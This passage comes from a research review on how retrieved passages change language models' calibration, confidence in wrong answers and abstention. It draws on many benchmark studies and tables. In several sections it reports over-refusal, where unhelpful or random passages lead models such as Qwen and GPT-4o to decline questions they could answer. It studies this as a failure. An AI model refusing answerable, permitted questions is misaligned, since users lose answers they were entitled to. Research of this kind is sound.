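Liu and colleagues used synthetic passages, which let them choose exactly what was wrong with each one. A passage from a real search may be out of date, discuss another person with the same name, or give only half of the answer. The researchers acknowledge that their categories may not cover such cases.

The prompt printed in the paper's appendix for generating irrelevant passages is a request for Gemini to write passages that support the correct answer. If the researchers had used it, the "irrelevant" condition would have contained three supporting passages, and higher confidence would have been justified. The prompt is probably mislabelled, because an example elsewhere in the paper includes a sourdough passage marked irrelevant, and Llama's ECE was much worse with three irrelevant passages (0.273) than with one supporting passage (0.093). Checking the generated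 passages would easily settle the matter.

The related passages may be too easy to dismiss. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, compared passages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written with passages from a search of Wikipedia. They told each model to answer from a single passage, or to output a fixed refusal if the passage didn't contain the answer. None of the passages did, so they could score each one by how likely the model was to answer anyway:

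distracting effect = 1 − P(refusal | question, passage)

The passages that Claude wrote on a related topic, without the answer, were among the least distracting. They are similar to the related passages that Gemini wrote for Liu and colleagues. The top search results were among the most distracting, and they became more so after a second program, called a reranker, sorted them by relevance. A wrong passage reaches the top only if it has features that the search system scores as relevant, and those same features seem to mislead the model that reads it. The results of Liu and colleagues may therefore understate the harm from related passages in practice.

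### Near misses and random documents

A rise in confidence does the most harm when accuracy falls at the same time. Several experiments have measured how much two kinds of text reduce models' accuracy: passages that look like they answer the question but don't, and random text.

Amiraz and colleagues gave seven open models a supporting passage and one distracting passage, using questions from Natural Questions. They called a distracting passage weak if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. Adding a hard passage lowered the models' accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the supporting passage alone, 80.1% with a weak passage added and 75.2% with a hard one. Falcon-3-3B, a much smaller model, scored 78.5%, 74.1% and 67.1% in the same three conditions.

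One question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The supporting passage contained the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. The hard passage mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but only as a common misconception. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The hard passage falls between related and misleading because it includes a wrong answer but identifies it as wrong. Part of the loss from hard passages may come from cases like this one rather than from passages that only share a topic with the question.

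*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of control that the confidence experiment lacks. Models answered 270 human-written questions about long documents. They were given the right document alone, with two or four near misses, or with two or four random documents. Each random document was a near miss for some other question, so the two kinds of added document came from the same pool, had similar lengths, and differed mainly in whether they matched the question's topic. The table shows the percentage of answers that a grading model accepted.

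| Model | Right document only | + 2 near misses | + 2 random | + 4 near misses | + 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Near misses lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 3 points more than random documents did when there were two documents, and by 4 points more when there were four. The difference is statistically significant when the two-document and four-document results are pooled (p = 0.016). Random documents hardly changed its score, even though four of them roughly tripled the length of the prompt. Gemini and Grok showed no consistent difference. Gemini scored slightly higher with four near misses than with four random documents, and Grok scored slightly higher with two near misses than with two random documents.

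The gap for GPT-5 mini is small enough that minor flaws in the experiment could matter. The prompts with two near misses were about 11% longer than those with two random documents, and each model answered each question only once per condition. Models also had instructions to reply "Not answerable" if the documents lacked the answer, and the grader marked those replies wrong. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from models being too cautious to answer, which is a much smaller problem than a confident mistake.

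Neither study measured stated confidence. Taken with the results of Liu and colleagues, they suggest that random text mostly doesn't change accuracy, so any overconfidence it causes must come from a rise in confidence. Near misses can cause overconfidence both by lowering accuracy and by raising confidence. Adding a request for a confidence score to the *MUDDLE* prompt would be an easy way to test this directly.

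### Confidence in wrong answers after a search

A model's average confidence across all its answers can rise because it has become surer of the correct ones. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, avoided this problem by looking only at questions that a model got wrong in every condition. They compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answering from memory, the same model with a prompt that let it use a search tool, and a version they had trained to search by rewarding correct answers.

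| Average stated confidence on wrong answers | From memory | Prompted to search | Trained to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the increase to noise in the search results, but they didn't vary the noise. Training also changed the model, so the largest increase can't be attributed to the passages alone. Without training, the increase was only 0.022 on Natural Questions and 0.052 on HotpotQA, partly because the model was already very confident in its mistakes.

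The same researchers found the opposite with a tool that runs code. On wrong answers to AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, average confidence fell from 0.968 for answers from memory to 0.915 with a prompt to use code and 0.868 after training. They suggest that running code gives the model definite feedback. A crashed program is hard to mistake for evidence that an answer is right, whereas a search nearly always returns some text.

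### Larger and proprietary models

Liu and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so their results may exaggerate the problem in the models that most people use. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which isn't a retrieval test, found that the larger model in each generation of a family had the better (lower) Brier score. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. Brier scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so better calibration may explain only part of that difference. On questions with no knowable answer, the strongest models were underconfident.

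Large models can still be overconfident when they search the web. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested two models on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large open model, got 30.49% right overall. When it stated 90% to 94% confidence, it was right only 53.33% of the time, and the other model was less accurate in that range. DeepSeek-V3.1's confidence was still useful for ranking its answers. Its accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70%, and more than twice its overall average when stated confidence was above 95%.

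Search can also lower a large model's accuracy. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp with 289 questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of them correctly without web access but only 7.6% with search turned on. If its stated confidence had stayed the same, its overconfidence would have grown by 15.6 percentage points.

These studies let models search freely, so they can't separate the effect of unhelpful passages from the difficulty of the questions. None of them measures the confidence a large model states after irrelevant text is added to a supporting passage.

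The confidence scores of proprietary models seem steady enough for an experiment on unhelpful passages. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, using two differently worded requests. The scores from the two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 across the models, with web search off and on. But correlation ignores constant differences, so one wording could still produce scores that are consistently 0.1 higher. The experiment would need to use the same wording in every condition.

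## Is a model with retrieval worse calibrated than the same model without it?

Retrieval usually doesn't worsen calibration if at least one of the passages contains the answer, because such a passage raises accuracy enough to justify higher confidence. If none of them contains the answer, the model is usually worse calibrated than it is without retrieval, though the result can depend on how confidence is measured and how refusals are treated.

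### Ten passages without the answer

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used English and Chinese questions from RGB, a public test set for retrieval-augmented generation. A Llama model answered the English questions and Qwen2.5-7B answered the Chinese ones, because each had more knowledge in that language. The prompt contained no passages, ten unhelpful passages that resembled the question, or a mixture of supporting and unhelpful passages.

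The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The entropy-based measure is 1 minus the ratio of the sampled answers' entropy to its maximum, so unlike agreement, it reflects the spread over all the answers.

| Confidence measure | English: no passages / ten unhelpful / one supporting and nine unhelpful | Chinese: same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, one answer | 0.445 / 0.139 / 0.208 | 0.477 / 0.441 / 0.119 |
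| Stated, five guesses, confidence in a second turn | 0.225 / 0.190 / 0.176 | 0.204 / 0.165 / 0.412 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.127 / 0.192 / 0.026 | 0.250 / 0.261 / 0.078 |
| Entropy of samples | 0.126 / 0.305 / 0.030 | 0.253 / 0.256 / 0.093 |

One supporting passage improved most of these scores, even among nine unhelpful ones. The exception in the table is the prompt for five guesses in Chinese, where the model may spread its confidence over the guesses and leave too little for the right one. Adding ten more unhelpful passages made little difference. For example, the entropy-based score for English only went from 0.030 to 0.033.

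With only unhelpful passages, calibration got worse by one measure and better by another. On the English questions, the entropy-based score worsened from 0.126 to 0.305, while the score for stated confidence in a single answer improved from 0.445 to 0.139. Zhou and colleagues tried four prompts for stated confidence, and all four gave better scores with ten unhelpful passages than with none, in both languages.

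On the Chinese questions, the two sampling-based scores in the table hardly moved. That looks reassuring until one takes accuracy into account. A model that always gave its own accuracy *a* as its confidence would get this Brier score:

Brier = a × (1 − a)

Without passages, 41.1% of Qwen's answers were right, so this constant forecast would score 0.242. Qwen's agreement score was 0.250, almost the same. With ten unhelpful passages, only 16.8% of its answers were right, and the constant forecast would score 0.140. Qwen scored 0.261. Its confidence had gone from roughly useless to much worse than useless, but the Brier score barely changed because a low accuracy also makes a good score easier to get. (This assumes that the accuracy figures and the Brier scores come from the same questions, as they appear to.)

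The same arithmetic makes the improvement in the Brier score for stated confidence in English hard to interpret. A model that is nearly always wrong can get an excellent Brier score by stating low confidence every time. Llama's score probably fell from 0.445 to 0.139 because it stated lower confidence, so the fall doesn't show that its answers became more useful.

### What leaving out refusals hides

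All these Brier scores exclude refusals, because Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a refusal is an alternative to answering and should not be scored as an answer. But retrieved passages change how often a model refuses, so each column of the table covers a different set of questions.

The published rates for Qwen are consistent with a test of 300 questions, so the counts can be calculated. The researchers had sampled Qwen's answers without passages and judged that it knew enough to answer 152 of the questions.

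| Prompt | Known questions: right / wrong / refused | All questions: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 119 / 33 / 0 | 120 / 172 / 8 |
| Ten unhelpful | 22 / 76 / 54 | 32 / 159 / 109 |
| One supporting and nine unhelpful | 150 / 2 / 0 | 259 / 41 / 0 |

The paper's main finding is that unhelpful passages led Qwen to refuse 54 questions it knew, as the middle row shows. Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal, and it affected 35.5% of the questions that Qwen should have answered. The passages led Qwen to answer even more of the known questions, 76, incorrectly.

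Qwen's refusals were also almost unrelated to what it knew. It refused 36% of the known questions and 37% of the rest, so removing the refusals left about the same mixture of known and unknown questions. It is therefore unlikely that the refusals kept the Chinese agreement score steady by removing the hard questions.

Zhou and colleagues also report an overall Brier score that counts refusals. It rose from 0.245 without passages to 0.325 with ten unhelpful ones, so calibration got clearly worse by this measure. If the score also uses agreement between samples, the refusals must have had an average squared error of about 0.44. A model that refused with complete certainty and was right to refuse half the time would have an error of 0.5, so Qwen seems to have refused consistently, and wrongly about half the time.

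### Medical questions with fixed options

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the trouble with refusals, because the experimenter can compare the probabilities of the options without letting the model write anything else. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, did this with nine open models and two sets of medical questions. Confidence was the probability of the model's top option, after rescaling so that the options added up to 1:

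P(option i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the log-probability the model gives option i. Each model answered with no passage, with an explanation supporting the right answer, with that explanation and two irrelevant passages, or with three irrelevant passages. The irrelevant passages came from unrelated questions, so they were much easier to dismiss than those in the Chinese and English test. The researchers measured adaptive calibration error, a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that chooses its bins to avoid any with only a few answers.

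The next table shows results for four of the models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions, with the passages placed before the question. The average confidence combines the published averages for right and wrong answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No passage: confidence / accuracy / error | Three irrelevant | One supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 57 / 52 / 5.6 | 85 / 52 / 33.7 | 96 / 86 / 9.8 |
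| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 / 49 / 12.1 | 59 / 47 / 11.9 | 81 / 89 / 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63 / 60 / 4.0 | 66 / 46 / 20.4 | 81 / 90 / 9.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40 / 38 / 2.2 | 39 / 32 / 7.2 | 50 / 73 / 22.4 |

Adding three passages about other medical questions raised Phi-3.5's average confidence by 28 percentage points but did not change its accuracy. The model had no way to refuse, so neither refusals nor a change in which questions it answered can explain the increase.

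The same kind of text made Qwen2.5-72B much worse calibrated too, but mainly because its accuracy fell by 15 points, while its confidence rose by 3. Qwen2.5-14B hardly changed. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence, which is a fair description of most of their models but not of Phi-3.5, which they single out as one of the best behaved.

Supporting passages increased the calibration error of the two Qwen models and Llama 2, three of the four models tested, by making them underconfident. Llama 2 was right 73% of the time with an average confidence of 50%. Underconfidence matters less in practice than overconfidence. Phi-3.5 stayed overconfident, by 10 points.

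Passage position had mixed effects. When the three irrelevant passages came between the question and the options, Phi-3.5's accuracy fell to 39% and its calibration error rose to 43.4%. For both Qwen models, a supporting passage helped least when it came after the options. Ozaki and colleagues recommend putting passages after the options to keep entropy low, but in their MedMCQA averages, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-14B had lower entropy on correct answers when the passage came earlier.

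The results for some of the other models should probably be excluded. With passages before the question, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 20.9%, whether or not the passages supported the answer. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, and the constant score suggests that the model picked the same option nearly every time. Something in the prompt format seems to have caused this failure. Yet the model's calibration error improved from 19.6% to 11.5%, so calibration error alone would make retrieval look beneficial.

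### Counting the options a model can't rule out

The *URAG* benchmark also turns every task into multiple choice, but measures uncertainty by the number of options in a *prediction set*. In this method, called conformal prediction, the experimenter first gives the model calibration questions with known answers, records the probability it assigns to each right answer, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of those probabilities reach. On a new question, every option that reaches the cutoff goes into the set. If the cutoff is 0.10 and the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.03, the set has three options. The benchmark averages the set sizes from this rule and from a second one that adds up probabilities, starting with the most likely option.

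The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer from memory and with several retrieval methods. The table compares its answers from memory with those from the simplest method, which puts ten retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Task | Accuracy: memory / retrieval | Average set size: memory / retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a code change (LCA) | 21% / 76% | 4.64 / 2.46 |
| Checking scientific claims (SciFact) | 45% / 70% | 2.59 / 1.94 |
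| Checking claims in dialogue (DialFact) | 47% / 72% | 2.55 / 2.05 |
| Checking health claims (HealthVer) | 45% / 54% | 2.62 / 2.65 |
| Completing Python code (ODEX) | 88% / 86% | 1.66 / 1.69 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 34% / 40% | 3.48 / 3.54 |

The sets shrank where retrieval helped a great deal, and stayed about the same or grew slightly where it helped little or not at all. The health task has only three possible verdicts, so an average set of 2.65 verdicts rules out almost nothing, even though accuracy rose by 9 points.

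Extra irrelevant documents lowered accuracy and certainty for most methods on two tasks, code changes and dialogue, but hardly affected ODEX. A harsher test replaced the document collection with healthcare text and showed the model its own confidence scores from an earlier pass. With RAPTOR, a method that searches summaries as well as the original text, accuracy on dialogue claims was 34%, compared with 43% without retrieval, and the average set grew from 2.55 to 2.69 of the three options. On ODEX, accuracy stayed at 87% and the average set grew from 1.52 to 1.55 options.

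Larger sets may make the model seem less certain, but they can also result from overconfidence, so they don't rule out confidence inflation. Suppose that irrelevant documents make a model put 95% on a wrong option for one question in five, leaving 2% for the right one. To catch 90% of right answers, the cutoff must fall to about 0.02, which gives every other question a larger set too. Because the lower cutoff corrects for the model's overconfidence, set size shows how useful the model's probabilities are for narrowing down the answer, not whether the raw probabilities became more or less confident.

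### Models that search the web

A model that runs its own searches chooses the queries and may read dozens of pages, so experimenters have less control over what it reads. Results for such models are easy to overstate.

In an often-cited comparison on the Chinese browsing benchmark BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou, Leon and colleagues report a calibration error of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 without web access and 65% with search. They conclude that search makes calibration worse, and add that the same trend appeared on OpenAI's original BrowseComp benchmark.

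If DeepSeek-R1 was overconfident at every level of confidence, its accuracy and calibration error imply that its average stated confidence was about 82% without search and 73% with it. Its accuracy fell further, from 23.2% to 7.6%, so its calibration got worse. In the same table, DeepSeek-V3 had a calibration error of 72% without web access, and DeepSeek's standard search mode, which presumably ran the same model, had one of 66%. On the same assumption, confidence again fell by about 10 points, but accuracy fell only from 8.7% to 4.8%, so calibration improved.

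Neither pair isolates the effect of browsing. The models without web access were told to answer from their own knowledge instead of refusing, while human testers typed the questions into the search products. Under the grading prompt, a response that stated no confidence also counted as 100% confident. Across the whole table, the median calibration error was 70% for the fifteen models without browsing and 56% for the nine search products. OpenAI's Deep Research had by far the lowest error, 9%, and the highest accuracy, 42.9%. These are different systems, so the medians don't prove that browsing helps, but they are evidence against a general rule that it harms calibration.

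A similar correction applies to Xuan and colleagues, who described the rise in Qwen2.5-3B's confidence in its wrong answers as worse calibration. Without search, the model got 15.5% of Natural Questions right and stated an average confidence of 88% on the wrong answers they examined. If that average is typical of all its answers, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 0.72. The trained search model was right 43.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.528. Although it was more confident in its wrong answers, it gave far fewer of them, so its calibration was probably better overall. On HotpotQA, where accuracy improved less, the same method gives an estimated gap of 0.67 without search, compared with a measured ECE of 0.699 with search.

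Search quality may affect calibration more than whether the model searches at all. Xuan and colleagues also tested the trained 3B model on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it got 34.8% right and its ECE was 0.610. With a commercial web search service, it got 76.2% right and its ECE was 0.213. Those figures imply an average stated confidence of about 96% and 97%, respectively. The model's confidence barely changed with the quality of what it read, so better search improved calibration by making more of its answers correct.

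Results in forecasting are also mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that predict future events, found that search consistently helped on macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on politics and on science and technology. The paper suggests that public web pages may hold more of the relevant information in some fields than in others.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% at labeling how confident one should be in various scientific claims. Choosing the right label is a factual question, and search helped Gemini answer it. The result doesn't show whether Gemini was less confident when its labels were wrong.

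Recent frontier models vary widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions where the evidence was either clean or buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. The share of wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence drops to about half under the part of the scoring that the researchers describe as provisional, but confident mistakes remained common under every scoring they tried. Because these figures compare clean evidence with buried evidence, they can't show whether either model would be better calibrated when answering from memory.

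Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions even without retrieval, which complicates all such tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the difficulty of one task by changing how close an estimate had to be to the truth. When an estimate only had to fall within 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. As the margin narrowed, they became overconfident because their stated confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. Browsing benchmarks use questions chosen to be hard, so models would probably have high calibration errors on them with or without a search tool.

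Acting on a decision may also raise a model's confidence. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), three methods of prompting agents for confidence all gave figures above the actual success rate. The authors suspect that an agent defends an action it has already chosen. *DualStake* (2026) describes a way to test this for search agents. The model states its confidence after its final search and again after its answer, having read the same evidence both times. If its confidence rose between the two, the passages couldn't be the cause of the increase.

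### Why the studies disagree

The mix of retrieved passages matters most. The same Qwen model had an agreement score of 0.078 or 0.261 depending on whether one of its ten passages contained the answer. An ordinary search finds a supporting passage for only some questions, so a study's average depends heavily on the quality of its search system. This would also explain why the small models tested by Liu and colleagues were better calibrated with real search results than when answering from memory, even though the results often didn't help.

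Unhelpful passages can only take away right answers that a model already had, so the harm they do depends on what the model knows. Zhou and colleagues sorted questions by how reliably the models answered them from memory. With ten unhelpful passages, accuracy fell on the questions the models knew well and rose somewhat on those they knew badly or not at all. A test made of easy questions will therefore find more harm than one made of obscure questions. Strong knowledge can also protect a model, as it did in the Python task, where irrelevant documents had little effect. The results may differ because the Python documents were easy to dismiss, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose passages that resembled the question.

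The oddest conflicts arise from differences in how confidence is measured. For example, Llama's stated confidence became better calibrated, while the confidence estimated from its sampled answers became worse calibrated. Both results can be true, because a model may write "40%" next to an answer when the passages look unhelpful and still give that answer nearly every time. Soudani and colleagues measured uncertainty using agreement between answers and token probabilities, so their finding that passages lower uncertainty is weak evidence of how much confidence a model would state.

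Refusals distort comparisons whether researchers count them as wrong answers or leave them out. For Qwen, leaving them out hid a large loss of useful answers. The medical results avoid this problem, and in them one model's confidence still rose sharply without good reason while another's barely changed, so the differences between models seem to be real.

### A threshold that stops working

These disagreements matter in practice for systems that answer only when confidence is high enough. Zhou and colleagues point out that retrieval systems often use a fixed confidence threshold, on the assumption that calibration stays the same as the available knowledge changes.

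Take an invented system that gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. With confidence c, answering is worth more than declining when

c − 3 × (1 − c) > 0

which means that c must be above 0.75. The developers test the model on 100 questions from memory. It gives 40 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 36 are right, and 60 answers at 0.4, of which 24 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The system gives the first 40 answers, declines the rest and scores 36 − 12 = 24 points.

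Then the developers add a search tool and keep the threshold. The table shows what could happen on the same 100 questions if every search failed or every search succeeded.

| Prompt | Answers at each confidence | Score, threshold 0.75 | Score, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 40 at 0.9 (36 right), 60 at 0.4 (24 right) | 24 | 24 |
| Related passages only | 40 at 0.9 (34 right), 30 at 0.8 (10 right), 30 at 0.4 (6 right) | −34 | 16 |
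| A supporting passage | 100 at 0.8 (90 right) | 60 | 0 |

When the search fails, the model's confidence in 30 poorly supported answers rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which puts them over the threshold. The system now gives 70 answers, 26 of them wrong, and would do better to decline every question. Raising the threshold to 0.85 fixes most of the problem. But when the search succeeds, the model is slightly underconfident, much as Qwen2.5-72B was on the medical questions, and the system withholds 90 right answers at the higher threshold.

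No single threshold works well in both cases, because an answer with a confidence score of 0.8 has a one-in-three chance of being right after a failed search and a nine-in-ten chance after a successful one. To choose correctly, the system would need information about the passages as well as the confidence score.

Tuning the threshold for bad passages doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues tried this with ten unhelpful passages in every prompt, choosing the threshold on separate development questions. The share of responses that were correct answers or justified refusals rose from 29.0% to 43.7%, but the model declined 77.0% of the questions it should have answered, up from 35.5% without a threshold.

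## Do models decline when the passages lack the answer or support a wrong one?

When a model replies "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, it shows low confidence through its behaviour instead of a number. Models usually abstain when the passages lack the answer, provided the prompt invites them to, but they abstain much less often when a passage supports a wrong answer.

A model that declines behaves as if its confidence were below a threshold. Retrieved passages can change that confidence. The prompt can change the threshold, because a model told that it may decline will probably do so more readily. If an experiment changes both the passages and the instructions, a drop in refusals could come from either.

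### What counts as enough information

To judge whether a model should have declined, experimenters need a standard for what the passages support. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

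The definition doesn't mention the true answer, so a false passage can be sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts by this definition. They gave it one worked example and asked it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, work through them, and then label the context sufficient or insufficient. Gemini's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer matched the human labels on 81%, but this method requires a reference answer, which a deployed system doesn't have.

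Gemini labeled 77.4% of contexts as sufficient in FreshQA, a set of time-sensitive questions with hand-picked web pages, compared with about 44% in HotpotQA and 45% in Musique, both sets of multi-step questions.

### Fewer refusals after retrieval

Joren and colleagues report that three leading models of 2024 declined less often when they had passages to read:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
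|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

They suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident. This is a conjecture, since they didn't measure how confidence changed.

Some of the drop in refusals is desirable, because a model that receives the answer should stop refusing. The figures don't separate questions with sufficient context from the rest.

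The prompts may also have differed. The published prompts for answering from passages limit the model to the search results and don't mention declining. The paper doesn't include a closed-book prompt for these three models. Gemini's 100% refusal rate is so extreme that something about the closed-book setup probably encouraged refusals. Joren and colleagues point to FreshQA's questions, whose answers change over time. A prompt that asked for an answer from search results but supplied none would also encourage refusals.

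Claude's 52% is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures in the same paper. They imply that Claude answered at least half the questions correctly on every set, which leaves at most 49% for refusals and wrong answers combined.

The paper's comparison is cleaner for Mistral-7B, because both of its prompts invited it to answer "I don't know". On Musique, passages lowered its refusals from 29.8% to 11.8%, raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, and slightly lowered its wrong answers, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, its refusals rose from 7.6% to 9.2% with passages. These results give little support to the idea that passages replace refusals with wrong answers.

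The models could also tell sufficient from insufficient context to some extent. On the 115 human-labeled cases, five models declined to answer 2% to 11% of the time when the context was sufficient and 50% to 73% when it wasn't. They still gave wrong answers to 15% (GPT-4o) to 40% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the questions with insufficient context.

### Right answers without enough information

According to Joren and colleagues, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions even when the context was insufficient. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, correctly answered 7% to 38%.

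They attribute most of this to memory, since the models could also answer many of the questions without passages. Guessing also helps, because a model has a 50% chance of guessing correctly on a yes/no question or on a question about which of two bands has more members.

In other cases, the passages and the model each supply part of the answer. One question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages describe the title as a video game and mention that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. They don't state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, but a model can infer it. Another question is about an actress's role in a sitcom. The passages list the cast of one of her films, and the model has to remember which cast member was in the sitcom.

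Labeling errors probably explain only a small part. Gemini's scores on the human-labeled cases imply that about 4 of the 53 contexts it labeled insufficient were sufficient, although it may make more errors on multi-step questions.

A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these right answers, so Joren and colleagues combine the label with the model's confidence to decide whether the system should answer.

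### Irrelevant text can make models decline

Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, found that irrelevant text can greatly increase abstention. They gave six models the right passage, no passage, or a random passage from another question. The prompts told the models to reply "Unanswerable" if they weren't sure.

The table shows how often three of the models declined questions that the right passage would have let them answer. SQuAD2 tests reading comprehension on Wikipedia. PubMedQA and BioASQ have biomedical yes/no questions, and QASPER has questions about computer science papers.

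| Model | SQuAD2: right / none / random | PubMedQA | BioASQ | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% / 40% / 100% | 30% / 92% / 100% | 0% / 46% / 0% | 41% / 98% / 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% / 13% / 84% | 25% / 65% / 100% | 0% / 14% / 0% | 12% / 84% / 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 45% / 60% / 100% | 37% / 30% / 96% | 0% / 3% / 0% | 3% / 21% / 20% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that random text consistently helps models abstain. They compare it with the correct passage, and by that comparison the conclusion holds on every dataset except BioASQ. Compared with no passage, random text increased refusals on SQuAD2 and PubMedQA, eliminated them on BioASQ, and usually reduced them on QASPER.

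Half the SQuAD2 questions have no answer in their passage. Mistral declined only 25% of those questions when given the original passage, but 84% when given a random one. The additional refusals raised its overall score by 4.6 points, even though it also refused most of the answerable questions when given a random passage.

Many of the refusals on answerable questions were unnecessary. Some SQuAD2 questions ask for general knowledge, such as which German poet was descended from Huguenots, and GPT-4o answered 60% of the answerable questions when it had no passage but none when it had a random one. This resembles the over-refusal that Zhou and colleagues found in Qwen.

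The zeros for BioASQ probably come from the prompt. PubMedQA also consists of yes/no questions, but its prompt listed "Unanswerable" as one of three permitted answers. The BioASQ prompt restricted answers to "yes" or "no", then mentioned "Unanswerable" in the next sentence. GPT-3.5 tended to answer "no" when given a random passage.

Wen and colleagues tested how prompt wording affects refusals on questions without passages. When they removed the yes/no instruction on BioASQ, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 80% for Google's Flan-T5 and from 3% to 56% for Llama 2, but GPT-3.5's fell from 36% to 29%. Replacing "Unanswerable" with "Maybe" on PubMedQA cut Vicuna's refusal rate from 90% to 9%.

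### One search helps, more searches hurt

The best recent evidence that retrieval increases abstention comes from *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026). They tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The retrieval system could search only wiki pages from before April 2025. For 300 of the 1,000 questions, the answer depended on something added to the wiki later, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. The search typically returned pages about horses and older kinds of armor.

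The researchers counted a refusal as correct only if it stated that the model lacked the information. They put replies that copper horse armor doesn't exist in a separate category, because a model with old documents has no basis for that claim. The table averages the results over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

| Response to unanswerable questions | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
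|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied that the item or feature exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Attempted an answer (the remainder) | About 50% | About 30% | About 36% |

In 33 of the 40 combinations, a single search made models both more likely to decline the unanswerable questions and more likely to attempt the answerable ones. The passages seem to have helped the models tell the two kinds of question apart, since a general increase in caution can't explain why they attempted more of the answerable ones.

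These results look like the opposite of those from Joren and colleagues mostly because the models declined at different rates without passages. On the human-labeled cases with insufficient context, the older models declined 50% to 73% of the time, and the *Minecraft* average of 56.4% is in the same range. Without passages, the older models declined 34% to 100% of questions and the newer ones only 17%, so a similar rate with passages can be a fall in one study and a rise in the other.

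Letting models request two more rounds of retrieval undid part of the benefit. Their refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell by 10 percentage points, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

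Extra passages may be part of the reason, since retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced refusals. But the prompt for further searches asked models whether the context was sufficient, which may have encouraged them to answer once they had finished searching. Thakur and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied questions that no document can answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. They report that search lowered the average abstention rate across nine models from 54.7% to 47.7%. However, the published results for each model average 53.6% without search, so the drop was closer to 6 points.

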